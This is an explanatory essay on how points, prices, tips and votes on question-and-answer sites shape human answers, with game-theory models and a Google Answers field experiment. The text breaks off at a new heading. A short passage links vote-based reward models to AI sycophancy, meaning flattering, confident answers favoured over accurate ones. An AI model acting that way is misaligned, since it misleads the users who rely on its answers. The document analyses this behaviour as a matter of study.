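# Incentives on question-and-answer platforms and what they predict about AI answers

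## How question-and-answer sites reward answers

On a question-and-answer site, one person posts a question and others write replies, which later visitors can usually read too. Askers and answerers are mostly strangers, so the site's operator has to give answerers a reason to reply. Operators have tried cash, points, public scores and badges. Two of the earliest large sites opened in 2002. Google began selling answers in April, and the South Korean web portal Naver opened a free service in October. Economists and computer scientists soon began to measure the effects of such rewards. Their findings are now also relevant to AI models, which write answers, learn from old human answers and are trained on human votes about new ones.

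### The platforms and their rules

Google Answers ran from April 2002 to late December 2006 and charged for every question, on terms described in *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008). The asker named a price between $2 and $200 and paid a 50-cent listing fee, which Google kept even if no answer came. Only Google Researchers, whom Google picked for their skill at searching the web rather than their knowledge of any subject, could post official answers. The Researcher received 75% of the price and Google the other 25%. Anyone could comment for free, and Google said it might recruit new Researchers from among the commenters. After reading the answer, the asker could leave a tip, all of which went to the Researcher.

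On Google Answers, a dissatisfied asker could have the question posted again and, if the second answer was no better, apply for a refund of everything but the listing fee, according to InternetNews' *Google Selling Answers*. Benjamin Edelman explains in *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers* that Google's staff decided whether an answer was bad enough for a refund. The site also showed each Researcher's average star rating, number of refunds and every past answer, so bad answers stayed visible.

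Yahoo Answers opened in December 2005 and closed on 4 May 2021. It rewarded users with points, never money. Any registered user could answer. The asker picked the best answer, and other users could vote for one if the asker did not. This is a best-answer rule, which gives the whole prize to the one answer the asker picks, although Yahoo softened it by giving a few points to everyone who answered. The table compares the points listed in Yahoo Answers (2009) with those in the site's last version, Yahoo Answers' *Points Table*, which includes two changes from December 2019.

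| Action | Points in 2009 | Points at closure |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | 100 | 100 |
| Ask a question | −5 | 0 |
| Choose a best answer to one's own question | 3 | 6 |
| Voters find no best answer to one's question | 5 returned | not listed |
| Answer a question | 2 | 2 |
| Delete one's own answer | −2 | −2 |
| Log in, once a day | 1 | 1 |
| Vote for a best answer | 1 | not listed |
| Write the best answer | 10 | 10 |
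| Receive a thumbs-up on a best answer (up to 50) | 1 each | 1 each |
| Break the site's rules | not listed | −10 |

Points raised a user's level, from one to seven, and with it the daily allowance, but they could not buy anything. In 2009 a newcomer could ask five questions and post 20 answers a day, while someone with 2,500 points could ask 20 and post 80. Yahoo also displayed the top ten users in each category. The system rewarded volume, since six answers that nobody picked earned 12 points, the same as one best answer (2 for replying and 10 for being picked). When the service was new, the blogger Greg Linden worried, in a comment quoted by Search Engine Watch, that people would answer as many questions as they could, fast, with no thought for accuracy. Deducting points for asking did little to limit questions, because anyone short of points could open a new account and collect another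 100, as Jain, Chen and Parkes (2009) point out in *Designing Incentives for Online Question and Answer Forums*.

Naver's Knowledge iN opened on 7 October 2002 and also works on points. By its twentieth anniversary it held 300 million questions and 500 million answers, according to Naver (2022), with some of the answers written by lawyers and tax accountants under a programme called eXpert. An asker could add up to 100 extra points to the reward for a question. Jain and colleagues state that askers could choose more than one best answer, but Naver (2024) presented multiple selection as new and wrote that askers could previously choose only one. Naver may have changed the rule between the two accounts. Since 24 April 2024, askers have been able to select as many answers as they like, questions have stayed open indefinitely, and any reader has been able to vote an answer up or down.

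Mahalo Answers, an American site that opened on 15 December 2008, let askers post questions for free or offer payment. According to Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson's *Why Pay?* (2010), askers paid in Mahalo Dollars, which cost one US dollar each, and any member could answer. The asker had a few days to pick a best answer, or to declare that there was none and take a full refund. If the asker did neither, members could vote. Winners could cash out once they had earned more than 40 Mahalo Dollars, and Mahalo then kept 25%. The average price was about $2.70, compared with roughly $21 on Google Answers. From February 2009, Mahalo also funded small rewards, initially 25 cents, for questions whose askers had offered nothing.

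On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched in 2008, askers pay nothing and answerers earn no money. The site grew into Stack Exchange, a network that *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) put at 130 communities, all with the same incentives. Readers vote answers up or down, and the asker can mark one as accepted. According to *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018), an upvote on an answer gives its writer 10 points of reputation, acceptance gives 15, and a downvote takes 2 points from the writer and 1 from the voter. Each user's total appears next to their name on every post, and users gain more control over the site as it rises. They need 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, although newcomers now also have "free votes", which Stack Overflow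 (2025) describes as a way to get them to return. In *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), Spolsky described reputation as a way of thanking people and conceded that a downvote feels like a slap in the face.

Stack Overflow has changed how much it rewards questions. An upvote on a question originally earned 10 reputation points. The company cut this to 5 in 2010, partly because a few users were slowly building reputation by posting hundreds or even thousands of questions (*Important Reputation Rule Changes*, 2010). In 2019 it restored the 10 points retroactively, reasoning that a good question takes skill, and forecast that 2.4 million people would benefit (*We're Rewarding the Question Askers*, 2019). In February 2026 it also let all users post open-ended questions, though the site had historically closed questions that lacked a single right answer (Stack Overflow, 2026).

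Quora, which opened to the public in 2010, and the Chinese site Zhihu, which started in 2011, had no points economy at first. Anyone may answer, and readers' votes help decide which answers appear at the top. The reward for a successful writer is an audience. Both sites later tried money as an incentive, and Quora has since turned into an aggregator of AI services, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026).

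Fenda, a Chinese phone app that opened in May 2016, let answerers set the price, reversing the usual arrangement. *Pay-per-Question* (Jan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had 10 million registered users within two months, and that its verified experts included doctors, entrepreneurs and film stars. An asker chose whom to ask and paid that person's fee. If the answerer didn't record a one-minute spoken reply within 48 hours, the asker got the money back. Anyone else could listen to the answer for 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, which the asker and answerer split evenly. Fenda took 10% of what each earned, so an asker who had paid $10 needed roughly 160 listeners to break even.

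| Site | Who pays | Who may answer | Who judges | What the winner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Answers (2002–2006) | Asker, $2 to $200 | Researchers whom Google selected | Asker; Google staff on refunds | 75% of the price, plus any tip |
| Naver Knowledge iN (from 2002) | Nobody; askers can add points | Any user | Asker; since 2024 also voting readers | Points |
| Yahoo Answers (2005–2021) | Nobody | Any registered user | Asker, or else voting users | 10 points, on top of 2 for answering |
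| Mahalo Answers (from 2008) | Asker, if willing; at times Mahalo | Any member | Asker, or else voting members | The price, less 25% at cash-out |
| Stack Exchange (from 2008) | Nobody | Any registered user | Asker and voting readers | 15 reputation for acceptance, 10 per upvote |
| Quora (from 2010), Zhihu (from 2011) | Nobody, at first | Any registered user | Voting readers | Prominence |
| Fenda (from 2016) | Asker, then listeners | The person the asker chose | Nobody formally | The fee and half of each listening charge, less 10% |

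### The instruments

On a question-and-answer site, a price is money the asker commits before anyone answers, so it can attract people who would otherwise have skipped the question. A tip is money the asker adds voluntarily, usually after receiving the answer. *Why Voluntary Contributions?* (Regner, 2005) makes this distinction for Google Answers. Tips are somewhat puzzling because the asker already has the answer, and a tip can motivate effort only if the answerer expected it, for instance because that asker had often tipped before.

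A vote is one reader's mark for or against an answer. A reputation score is a public running total or average of the ratings on a person's past answers. The choice between total and average matters because a poor answer lowers an average, such as Google's stars, while a total, such as Stack Overflow's, mostly grows with the number of posts. A badge is a token for reaching a set target. On Stack Overflow, the targets range from getting a certain number of upvotes on one post to visiting daily for a set period.

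A bounty is a reward in money or points that someone posts in advance for whoever solves a stated question or task. Stack Overflow (2009) introduced bounties for neglected questions. The asker needed at least 100 reputation, and the question had to be two days old with no accepted answer. An asker stakes 50 to 500 points of their own reputation, which are deducted when the bounty is posted (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, 2021). Within eighteen months the company judged its first rules too strict (Stack Overflow, *Improvements to Bounty System*, 2010). Cash bounties are common in software. On Bountysource, users offer money for fixing a reported fault in a program, and several developers may work on it at once, but only one gets the money (*Bounties in Open Source Development on GitHub*, 2019). China's "witkey" sites offer similar rewards for tasks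 such as designing a logo, and the requester chooses the winner.

### What studies measure, and how it can mislead

The number of answers a question gets, their length, and the hours until the first one arrives can simply be counted, but quality has to be judged. The asker rating comes from the person who asked, as stars or a best-answer mark, and the expert rating comes from trained outside raters. Archival value is how useful a question and its answers are to later readers. Hsieh and colleagues estimated it by asking workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, whether good answers to a question would be of lasting use to others. The workers saw only the question, so the scores measure its promise, not the value of the answers it actually got.

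These measures can diverge because different people supply them, and because an answerer can improve some much more easily than others. People ask when they do not know the answer, so their star ratings reflect whether a reply was convincing and came in time. A rater who checks the sources may judge the same reply differently. Length is easy to add, and Chen and colleagues found that a higher price at Google Answers led to longer answers but not better ones. Harper and colleagues found that paying more did raise quality. The two findings may differ partly because Chen and colleagues scored only the official answer, while other studies scored all the answers a question received. Archival value can also differ from the asker's satisfaction. A question about people's favourite films may please its asker but be useless to anyone a year later, which is seldom true of a question about the causes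 of a housing crisis.

Crowding out is a fall in voluntary effort that follows an offer of payment for the same activity. Hsieh and colleagues give the example that a restaurant expects its customers to pay, but a guest who offers money for a home-cooked meal may insult the host. One psychological explanation is that payment feels controlling, so people who used to answer questions for enjoyment begin to see answering as a badly paid job. Small payments are riskier because they may weaken a motive without being large enough to make up for it. Members of Knowledge iN told interviewers that they answered out of altruism, personal interest and a wish to learn, and a few cents an answer could weaken those motives. The decline may appear only in answers to unpaid questions on the same site, or only after payments stop, if people who once answered for free do not start again.

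A selection effect is a difference that comes from who or what enters a group, and that an observer mistakes for an effect of the reward. Google hand-picked its Researchers while Yahoo let anyone answer, so a gap in quality between the two sites could come from the money or the vetting. Jan and colleagues list average waits for a first answer of about 8 hours on Yahoo Answers, 37 on Google Answers and 58 on Stack Overflow, but these differences don't isolate the effect of payment. Selection also affects comparisons within a single site, because askers pay more for harder questions and answerers choose which ones to take up. Of some 10,000 Google Answers questions that Chen and colleagues downloaded, only 38% had an answer. Selection can even hide crowding out. Hsieh and colleagues note that people put off by small payments will leave a paid site or never join it, so a study of those who stay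 may find little crowding out. The best remedy is for researchers to randomly assign rewards to comparable questions. Site records are weaker evidence of cause, though they cover many more answers over much longer periods.

### Where rewards occur around AI answers

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce a fluent reply to almost any question in seconds. Sites that reward each answer with points or cash also reward these replies unless someone detects them and objects. In 2023, Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike over a company policy that, according to their open letter, *Moderation Strike*, left AI-generated content "de facto allowed on the network".

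Votes now also shape the AI models that answer questions. Companies that build these models show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They use these records, called preference data, to rank models and to train a reward model, which learns to score answers roughly as the voters would. They then train the answering model to produce answers that score higher. The voter is in much the same position as a Yahoo asker picking a best answer, and often cannot check the reply. But Yahoo's points motivated people to make an effort, whereas training changes the model itself. Crowding out concerns human motives, so it has no obvious counterpart in the model, though it may still affect the people who vote. The incentive to please a judge who cannot check the answer carries over much more directly.

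Sites have also found buyers for their archives. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) carries an advertisement for "Stack Data Licensing", which offers the site's technical knowledge for improving AI. Such an archive can become part of a model's training corpus, the text it learns from, and the old votes and acceptance marks can serve as ready-made labels of quality. Meanwhile, Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, describes expert answerers abandoning the site on which AI models trained. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, counts 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014.

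## What game theory predicts about prizes, shares and votes

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what other people do. Economists and computer scientists have used it to work out how people would behave under a site's reward rule if they cared only about the reward. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The assumption that people care only about the reward leaves out most of what motivates a volunteer on Stack Overflow. It better describes someone who pastes machine-written text into a paid site, so models from around 2010 may fit some of today's answerers better than the volunteers of that time.

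### When to answer

Jain and colleagues model when people choose to answer a question. Each of n people holds a different piece of relevant information, and the pieces are equally valuable to the asker. There is a fixed number of rounds, and each person picks one in which to answer. They can see earlier answers and include that information in their own, and answering takes no effort. Let v(k) be the value to the asker of k pieces. The asker closes the question as soon as the value of the answers reaches a private threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and v(n). If one piece has 70% of the value of the full set, an asker who has received one piece is satisfied with probability 0.7.

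Under a best-answer rule, the asker gives a single point to the most valuable answer. Later answers contain everything in the earlier ones, so the point goes to somebody who answered in the last round before the question closed. If several people did, the asker picks one of them at random. Someone who waits can therefore give a better answer but risks the question closing first.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on whether the pieces of information are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if each new piece adds less value than the one before, and complements if each adds more. Two restaurant names are substitutes for someone who wants lunch in Times Square, since that person will eat in only one. Advice to walk the Freedom Trail and advice to have lunch at a market on the Trail are complements for someone with a day in Boston, because together they make a plan.

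The smallest case has two people, Ann and Ben, and two rounds. If both answer in the first round, the asker has both pieces, closes the question and picks one of them at random, so Ann expects 1/2 of a point. If Ben answers in the first round and Ann waits, the question closes without her with probability v(1)/v(2). Otherwise she posts an answer containing both pieces and wins, so she expects 1 − v(1)/v(2) points. If Ben waits, Ann expects 1/2 of a point by waiting too and v(1)/v(2) by answering first, because she then wins only if her single piece satisfies the asker.

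When the ratio v(1)/v(2) is 0.7, the pieces are substitutes. If Ben answers at once, Ann gets 0.5 by joining him and 0.3 by waiting. If Ben waits, she gets 0.7 by going first and 0.5 by waiting. She therefore answers at once whatever he does, and so does he. When the ratio is 0.3, the pieces are complements and both comparisons reverse, so Ann and Ben wait until the last round. Jain and colleagues prove that, for any number of people and rounds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to answer in the first round with substitutes and in the last round with complements. With complements, the asker in Boston hears nothing until the last round.

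This result still holds when people come and go and don't know how many rivals they have. Someone with a substitute then answers on arrival, and someone with a complement answers just before leaving. Jain and colleagues also cite records from Naver, where the last answer won more often than the one before it, to support the idea that people build on earlier replies.

Chatbots make the first round very short. Suppose a machine-written reply supplies one piece of information within seconds, and the only person who has the other piece needs an hour to write it up. With a ratio of 0.7, the asker closes the question 70% of the time before that person finishes, and the second piece never reaches the site. The asker is content, but later readers and any AI model trained on the archive get half the information. Naver's decision in 2024 to leave questions open indefinitely avoids this loss.

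### Dividing the prize

Since a single prize tempts people to hold back, Jain and colleagues tried two rules that also give something to those who answer early. With proportional shares, the asker divides the point according to how much value each round added to the final total, and people who answered in the same round split that round's share equally. If Ben answers at once, Ann gets 1/2 by joining him. If she waits, the question remains open with probability 1 − v(1)/v(2). She then receives her piece's share of the total value, which is also 1 − v(1)/v(2), so her expected share from waiting is (1 − v(1)/v(2))².

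| v(1)/v(2) | Answering with Ben | Waiting, best-answer rule | Waiting, proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When the ratio is 0.3, proportional shares fix the problem, but only just. If Ben answers now, waiting earns 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, a hundredth of a point less than answering with him. Going first is also better if Ben waits, since it earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. At 0.2, waiting earns 0.64 and both hold back again. The cut-off is about 0.293, below which a lone first piece is worth too little for its share to compensate. With three or more people the fix is weaker still. If the pieces add value in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, everyone answering at once becomes an equilibrium, but so does everyone answering in any later round. For substitutes, proportional shares keep the good outcome as the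 only equilibrium.

The other rule, approval voting, gives one point to each of the k most recent answers, where k is more than one and less than the number of people, so there must be at least three people. This is easier for the asker, who only has to name winners, whereas proportional shares require a number for the value of each round. Suppose three people compete for two points, and their pieces of information are complements that add 1, 2 and 3 units of value. If everyone answers at once, each expects 2/3 of a point. Someone who waits is sure of a point if the question stays open, but that happens only half the time, so nobody gains by waiting.

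But having several winners can also encourage people to wait. Suppose the three pieces instead add 3, 2 and 1 units and are substitutes. If all three people wait until the last round, each again expects 2/3, while anyone who goes first wins only if one piece satisfies the asker, which has probability 1/2. Everyone waiting is now an equilibrium, for a question that the best-answer rule would have settled immediately. No single k works for both kinds of question. In calculations for ten people, Jain and colleagues found that a site needs at least six winners to make prompt answers possible when each piece is worth twice the last, and at most five to guarantee them when each is worth half the last.

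Jain and colleagues prove that no reward rule meeting three reasonable conditions can make answering at once the only equilibrium for every question. The rule must treat all users alike, and its payments must stay the same if everyone answers the same number of rounds later. It must also never pay a less valuable contribution more than a more valuable one, and must at least sometimes pay it less. Paying everyone equally would make answering at once the only equilibrium, since users would care only about answering before the question closes, but it breaks the third condition because a useless answer earns as much as a good one.

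Proportional division also does worse when effort is taken into account. In *Optimal Mechanisms with Budget for User Generated Contents*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied how a site should split a fixed budget to get the most total quality from its contributors. They proved that the common practice of dividing it in proportion can perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

### Who enters, and how hard they try

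When answering takes no effort, everyone eventually answers. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) lets people choose whether to answer, and assumes that even the worst answer takes some effort because its writer has to read the question. Potential answerers are equally able, and better answers take more effort. A judge ranks the answers perfectly and awards prizes by rank. In equilibrium, each person answers with some probability and picks a quality at random from a range that extends down to the worst possible answer. They cannot all choose the same quality, because anyone could then win outright by doing slightly better.

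Suppose ten people could answer a question that offers a single $10 prize. Someone with an answer of a given quality wins only if none of the other nine submits a better one. If each of them does so with probability x, expected winnings are $10 × (1 − x)^9, which in equilibrium must equal the cost of an answer of that quality. If the worst possible answer costs $1 of effort, (1 − x)^9 is 0.1 and each person enters with probability 0.23, so the question draws about 2.3 answers on average. If a chatbot cuts the cost of the worst answer to one cent, the probability rises to 0.54 and the average to 5.4. But for an answer good enough to cost $5, (1 − x)^9 is 0.5, so the question attracts an average of 0.74 answers of that quality or better, whether the worst answer costs a dollar or a cent.

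With a perfect judge, bad answers that take little effort to write accumulate below the good ones without driving them out. If AI also makes good answers easier to write, their number goes up. The model assumes that judging takes no effort, but someone has to read 5.4 answers instead of 2.3 and rank them correctly.

Ghosh and McAfee also asked how a site should distribute attention, the main reward on Quora or Stack Overflow. Hiding weaker answers discourages poor ones, but it also reduces the total reward for taking part. The site can't transfer the lost attention to the top answer, because people who read the second answer have already read the first. Quality improves across the whole range, including the best answer and the average, when every rank except the last gets as much attention as possible. The last should get only enough to make up for the effort of writing the worst answer,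 which is close to zero for machine-written text. In practice, this means showing every answer unless everyone who could have answered has done so, in which case the site hides only the poorest.

If an AI service satisfies readers who would otherwise have visited the site, answers at every rank get less attention, and the same model predicts that people will write fewer and worse answers.

A site can move money between ranks, which changes the advice. Under a condition that linear and exponential costs both satisfy, giving the entire budget to the winner maximizes the expected quality of the best answer. Small payments to everyone who enters, like Yahoo's two points for any answer, bring in more people but do not improve the best answer. Ghosh and McAfee find that charging a small entry fee and adding it to the winner's prize does improve it. The fee drives some people away, but those who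 remain aim for higher quality, and the second effect is larger. The effect on total quality is less clear. With exponential costs, a fee raises total quality when the budget is small, and a subsidy raises it when the budget is large.

*Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2012) models people who differ in ability and can answer, rate others' answers or do nothing. The best answer earns a high reward in points and every other answer a lower one. If quality depends on knowledge alone, as it might for a medical question, people answer only when their ability exceeds a cut-off. The site can set that cut-off wherever it likes by raising or lowering the points, which cost it no money. This works even if the asker often picks the wrong winner, as long as better answers are more likely to win.

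In the same model, everyone answers, however little they know, if the lower reward alone is worth more than the effort of answering and they could not earn more by rating. When a reply took ten minutes to write, two points may have tempted few people who had nothing to say. A chatbot reduces that effort so much that almost any reward for taking part outweighs it. The remedy within the model is to reduce the points or abolish those given merely for answering.

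When the quality of an answer depends on effort as well as ability, as with a request for working code, Ghosh and Hummel find that a site that ranks answers perfectly cannot get everyone to do their best. The least able person who chooses to answer will lose to any rival, because every rival is abler and also trying hard. That person wins only when nobody else answers, and then a careless reply would win too, so effort is pointless. If the ranking contains some error, extra effort always improves the odds a little, and the site may be able to set rewards that draw full effort from everyone, provided the burden of effort does not rise too quickly. A completely random ranking would not work, because effort would again make no difference.

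Ghosh explains in *Social Computing and User-generated Content* that on sites with very large audiences, people who want exposure post a flood of low-quality work if exposure doesn't depend on quality. Ranking by readers' votes ties exposure to quality, and as the audience grows, even the worst contributions in equilibrium approach the best possible quality. Sharing attention in proportion to positive votes draws more contributions than ranking does, but of lower quality. These results assume that votes reflect quality. Ghosh lists as an open problem that the people who rate contributions often compete with the people who wrote them.

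### Payment and the look of generosity

In the models so far, a larger reward never makes people less willing to answer, so they can't explain crowding out. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* offers an explanation based on reputation. A person deciding whether to do a good deed weighs how much they care about the cause, the pay multiplied by how much they care about money, the effort, and what the deed will lead others to believe about them. People like to look generous and dislike looking greedy. Observers can't see motives directly, so they infer them from what the person did and how much it paid. Payment makes a good deed weaker evidence of generosity, because the person may have acted for the money.

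A simplified case shows how this can reduce the supply of answers. Suppose 20 members of a site like helping. Each gets $1 worth of enjoyment from answering and $2.50 worth of reputation if readers are sure they are a helper, and the effort costs them $3. Without payment, each gains 50 cents, so all 20 answer. The site then offers 50 cents per answer, and 15 members who care only about money start posting quick replies. Only 57% of the 35 answerers are now helpers, so the reputation from answering falls to $1.43. A helper gets $1 + $0.50 + $1.43 = $2.93 for $3 of effort, so helpers begin to drop out. Each departure makes the remaining answerers less likely to be helpers, which lowers the reputation further, and the site can end up with 15 paid answers instead of 20 free ones. Once the reputation is gone, the site must pay more than $2 an answer to bring the helpers back.

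Bénabou and Tirole show that total supply can fall as pay rises over a wide range, possibly with a sharp drop as soon as pay exceeds zero. They also apply the model to self-image, which matters on sites where people write under pseudonyms, because someone nobody recognises may still want to think they answer out of kindness. Public honours make good deeds more visible, which usually encourages them, but if some people care much more about appearances than others do, observers begin to suspect that the deeds are for show. A reputation score beside every post could invite the same suspicion.

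The theory has some experimental support. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier relied on the fact that people can be motivated by a wish to look good only when others are watching. They found that money crowded out this motive, and concluded that payment is more likely to backfire for good deeds done in public. Answers on question-and-answer sites are public, so the finding may apply to them.

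If readers suspect that someone used a chatbot to produce a fluent answer in ten seconds, they can infer little from it about that person's knowledge or goodwill. The doubt that payment creates in Bénabou and Tirole's model could then arise on a site that pays nothing, and human answerers would lose part of their reward without any change in the rules. This extends the theory and would need its own evidence.

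### Paying for the part a site can measure

An answer has several qualities, and a site can usually measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer whose worker divides attention among several tasks. They mostly assumed that the burden on the worker depends only on total attention. An extra minute is then equally burdensome on any task, so the worker spends it where the pay per minute is highest. By the same reasoning, an answerer who gains more votes per minute from polishing the prose than from checking the facts will spend the extra time on the prose.

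To get both polish and checking, the site would have to reward both at the same rate. If it can't measure checking, it can't reward it, so it would have to stop rewarding polish too in order to protect checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of some tasks exist and workers respond strongly to pay. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it. Their main example is bonuses for teachers based on pupils' test scores, which critics feared would displace curiosity and writing skills. They also note that a magazine may pay freelance writers by the word and its own reporters a salary. A fixed wage relies on people doing some of the work for its own sake, as volunteers do, and payment can weaken that motive.

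They also recommend splitting the job, with one worker doing the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another doing the remaining tasks under weak ones. A site could reward answer writers through votes and pay checkers a flat fee.

Training an AI model on votes resembles paying a bonus for test scores. Voters who do not check an answer can still see that it is clear, long, confident and agreeable, so the reward model scores these traits highly, whether or not the answer is accurate. This reasoning would lead one to expect sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Developers can train less hard against the score, much as an employer can reduce a bonus, but they must then rely on whatever habits the model acquired earlier in its training instead of on a conscientious worker.

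### When filler pays

In the entry models, someone motivated only by money posts an answer if the chance of winning multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost of writing it. Suppose a question carries a $10 prize, and filler, meaning a reply that its author made no attempt to get right, wins 2% of the time because askers make mistakes. The expected winnings are $0.20. When filler took a few minutes to type, at a cost of perhaps $1 in time, each reply lost 80 cents on average. If the cost falls to one cent and nothing else changes, each reply gains 19 cents on average.

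The 2% will fall as more filler arrives, but not quickly enough to help. Suppose filler takes the prize one time in five, however much of it there is, and each piece has an equal chance. Filler's expected winnings then total $2. If each piece costs a dollar to produce, adding more stops being profitable after two pieces. If each costs a cent, it stops after 200, and the asker has to find the good answers among them.

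Requiring a deposit can make filler unprofitable. If everyone who answers stakes an amount D and loses it on rejection, the expected profit from a filler answer is 0.02 × $10 − 0.98 × D − $0.01. This is negative once D exceeds about $0.19, so a stake of 20 cents is enough. The necessary deposit rises with the prize, to about $2.03 for a $100 question with the same odds.

Honest answerers bear part of the cost. One who has a 30% chance of winning and spends $2 worth of time expects a profit of $1 without the deposit and about $0.86 with it. For one who faces many good rivals, has a 10% chance and spends 90 cents' worth of time, the deposit turns an expected profit of 10 cents into a loss of 7 or 8. Because nearly everyone loses under a best-answer rule, the site does better to confiscate deposits only from answers it judges to be filler. If it catches half the filler, the deposit has to double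 to about 38 cents, but an honest answerer whom the site wrongly accuses one time in twenty then loses only about 2 cents on average. Ghosh and McAfee's entry fee suggests giving the confiscated money to the winner.

### Where real sites depart from the models

Jain and colleagues' model ignores the time it takes to write an answer by hand, so it helps predict when people will answer but is of little use in predicting whether they will. Chatbots cut that time to almost nothing, as the model assumes, but they undermine its other assumption that every answer contains a new piece of information, because two hundred chatbot replies to one question may contain only one piece between them.

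The models also assume an honest asker. In Jain and colleagues' model, the asker closes the question when satisfied and rewards the most valuable answer. Some real askers abandon their questions or cannot tell which answer is right. On a site that pays for answers, an asker may declare that none was good enough, take the refund and use the answers anyway. If answerers had to post deposits and the asker could keep them, an asker who rejected a good answer would gain both the refund and the deposit.

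The assumption that each person has one account is the most fragile. In the two-person case, if both answer at once and Ben also posts from an extra account, an asker who picks at random gives him the point two times in three. Under approval voting with two winners, he could take both places. A cash deposit works better against this than a penalty in points, because he has to stake it again for every answer, whichever account he uses.

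## Field experiments on prices, tips and upvotes

A model's predictions about rewards depend on assumptions about what people want, so researchers have run field experiments to see how rewards affect actual answerers. The researchers use a real site as ordinary members would, vary one reward, and do not tell the answerers that they are in a study. Most of these experiments tested money. Two, both at Google Answers, reached opposite conclusions about whether paying more gets a better answer.

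### Google Answers at $20 and $30

Chen and colleagues began with questions that the public had sent to the Internet Public Library, a free reference service. To find questions on which extra work would improve the answer, they chose ones that had taken the library's volunteers about an hour, and dropped any that their own assistants could answer within ten minutes or could not answer within thirty. The 100 they kept included questions about why people get scared at scary films and whether a cat that gnawed a metal lamp had an eating disorder.

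Between July and December 2005, the researchers posted the questions on Google Answers, 25 under each of four offers. Two offers were plain prices. The other two added a sentence promising a $10 tip, one for any answer and the other only for a good answer. In practice, a good answer was one the assistants rated at least four stars out of five.

| Offer | What the Researcher keeps if the asker pays as promised | Answers analysed, from 25 questions |
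|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15.00 | 17 |
| $30 | $22.50 | 23 |
| $20, plus $10 tip for any answer | $25.00 | 18 |
| $20, plus $10 tip for a good answer | $25.00 | 17 |

Both tip offers were worth more to a Researcher than the $30 price, yet they drew fewer answers. Researchers may not have believed the offers. Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier asker who had promised a tip in advance, and they used a new username for every question to keep the asker's reputation out of the experiment. Each promise therefore came from a stranger with no record of tipping, so the experiment could not test Regner's point about askers known to tip.

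*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested the same promise on chatbots, ending prompts to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with an offer of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 "for a perfect response", or with a remark that there would be no tip. A model cannot collect the money, so a change in its answers would show sensitivity to wording, not the effect of payment on effort.

To judge quality, Chen and colleagues hired sixteen graduate students who had taken a course in library reference work. Eight of them rated each answer without seeing the price, the tip or who had written it. They first scored specific qualities, such as whether the sources were credible and whether the answer covered every part of the question, and then gave an overall mark from 1 to 5. Their marks agreed well (the intraclass correlation was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated 125 random answers from the site's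 archive, and rated them lower than the original askers had.

Neither the price nor the promise of a tip had a significant effect on quality, but the Researcher's average star rating from earlier work did predict it. Chen and colleagues described the price result in their abstract as a "significantly longer, but not better, answer". The figures in their 2008 working paper show that "longer" and "not better" rest on different evidence.

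| Answers | Extra words per extra dollar (standard error) | Did price predict quality? | Did reputation predict quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 from the experiment | 7.5 (23.0) | No | Yes |
| 125 from the archive | 13.1 (2.5) | No | Not significantly |
| All 200 | 12.6 (2.1) | No | Yes |

An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error, a measure of how far chance might push it, before researchers call it significant. The estimated link between price and length in the 75 experimental answers is far below that threshold. An extra $10 could have produced anything from roughly 380 fewer words to 530 more. The significant link comes from the site's archive, where askers set their own prices and presumably paid more for questions that needed longer answers. Google also told them to expect more detail for more money. The claim that a higher price causes longer answers therefore rests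 mostly on the archive, but Chen and colleagues repeated it in the abstract of the version published in 2010.

The claim that paying more doesn't improve answers has experimental support, but the experiment was small. Given the margin of error on its 75 answers, an extra $10 could have improved quality by about a third of a standard deviation or worsened it by a whole one. Ruling out a modest benefit would have required several hundred questions.

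The reputation result is stronger in one respect, because the raters could not see the star ratings and be swayed by them. But Researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment chose their own questions, and those with the best records may have picked questions they knew they could answer well. A Researcher whose average rating was just a tenth of a star higher also wrote about 137 more words.

Chen and colleagues suggest two ways a good record could benefit a Researcher. Askers sometimes requested a Researcher by name, and they may also have trusted a well-rated one when they could not judge the answer themselves. Either would give Researchers a reason to protect their ratings, but the same figures would appear if some Researchers were simply better at the job and were rated higher for it. These explanations have different implications once Researchers can use chatbots. Researchers protecting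 their ratings would check a machine-written draft before posting it. If ratings only identified people who searched well by hand, they would no longer predict much once those people let a chatbot do the searching.

The experiment also used answer length as a measure of effort. In 14 cases the assistants asked the Researcher how much time the answer had taken, and the reported time rose with the word count (a correlation of 0.635). The length of a chatbot's answer doesn't indicate effort in this way.

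### "You get what you pay for"

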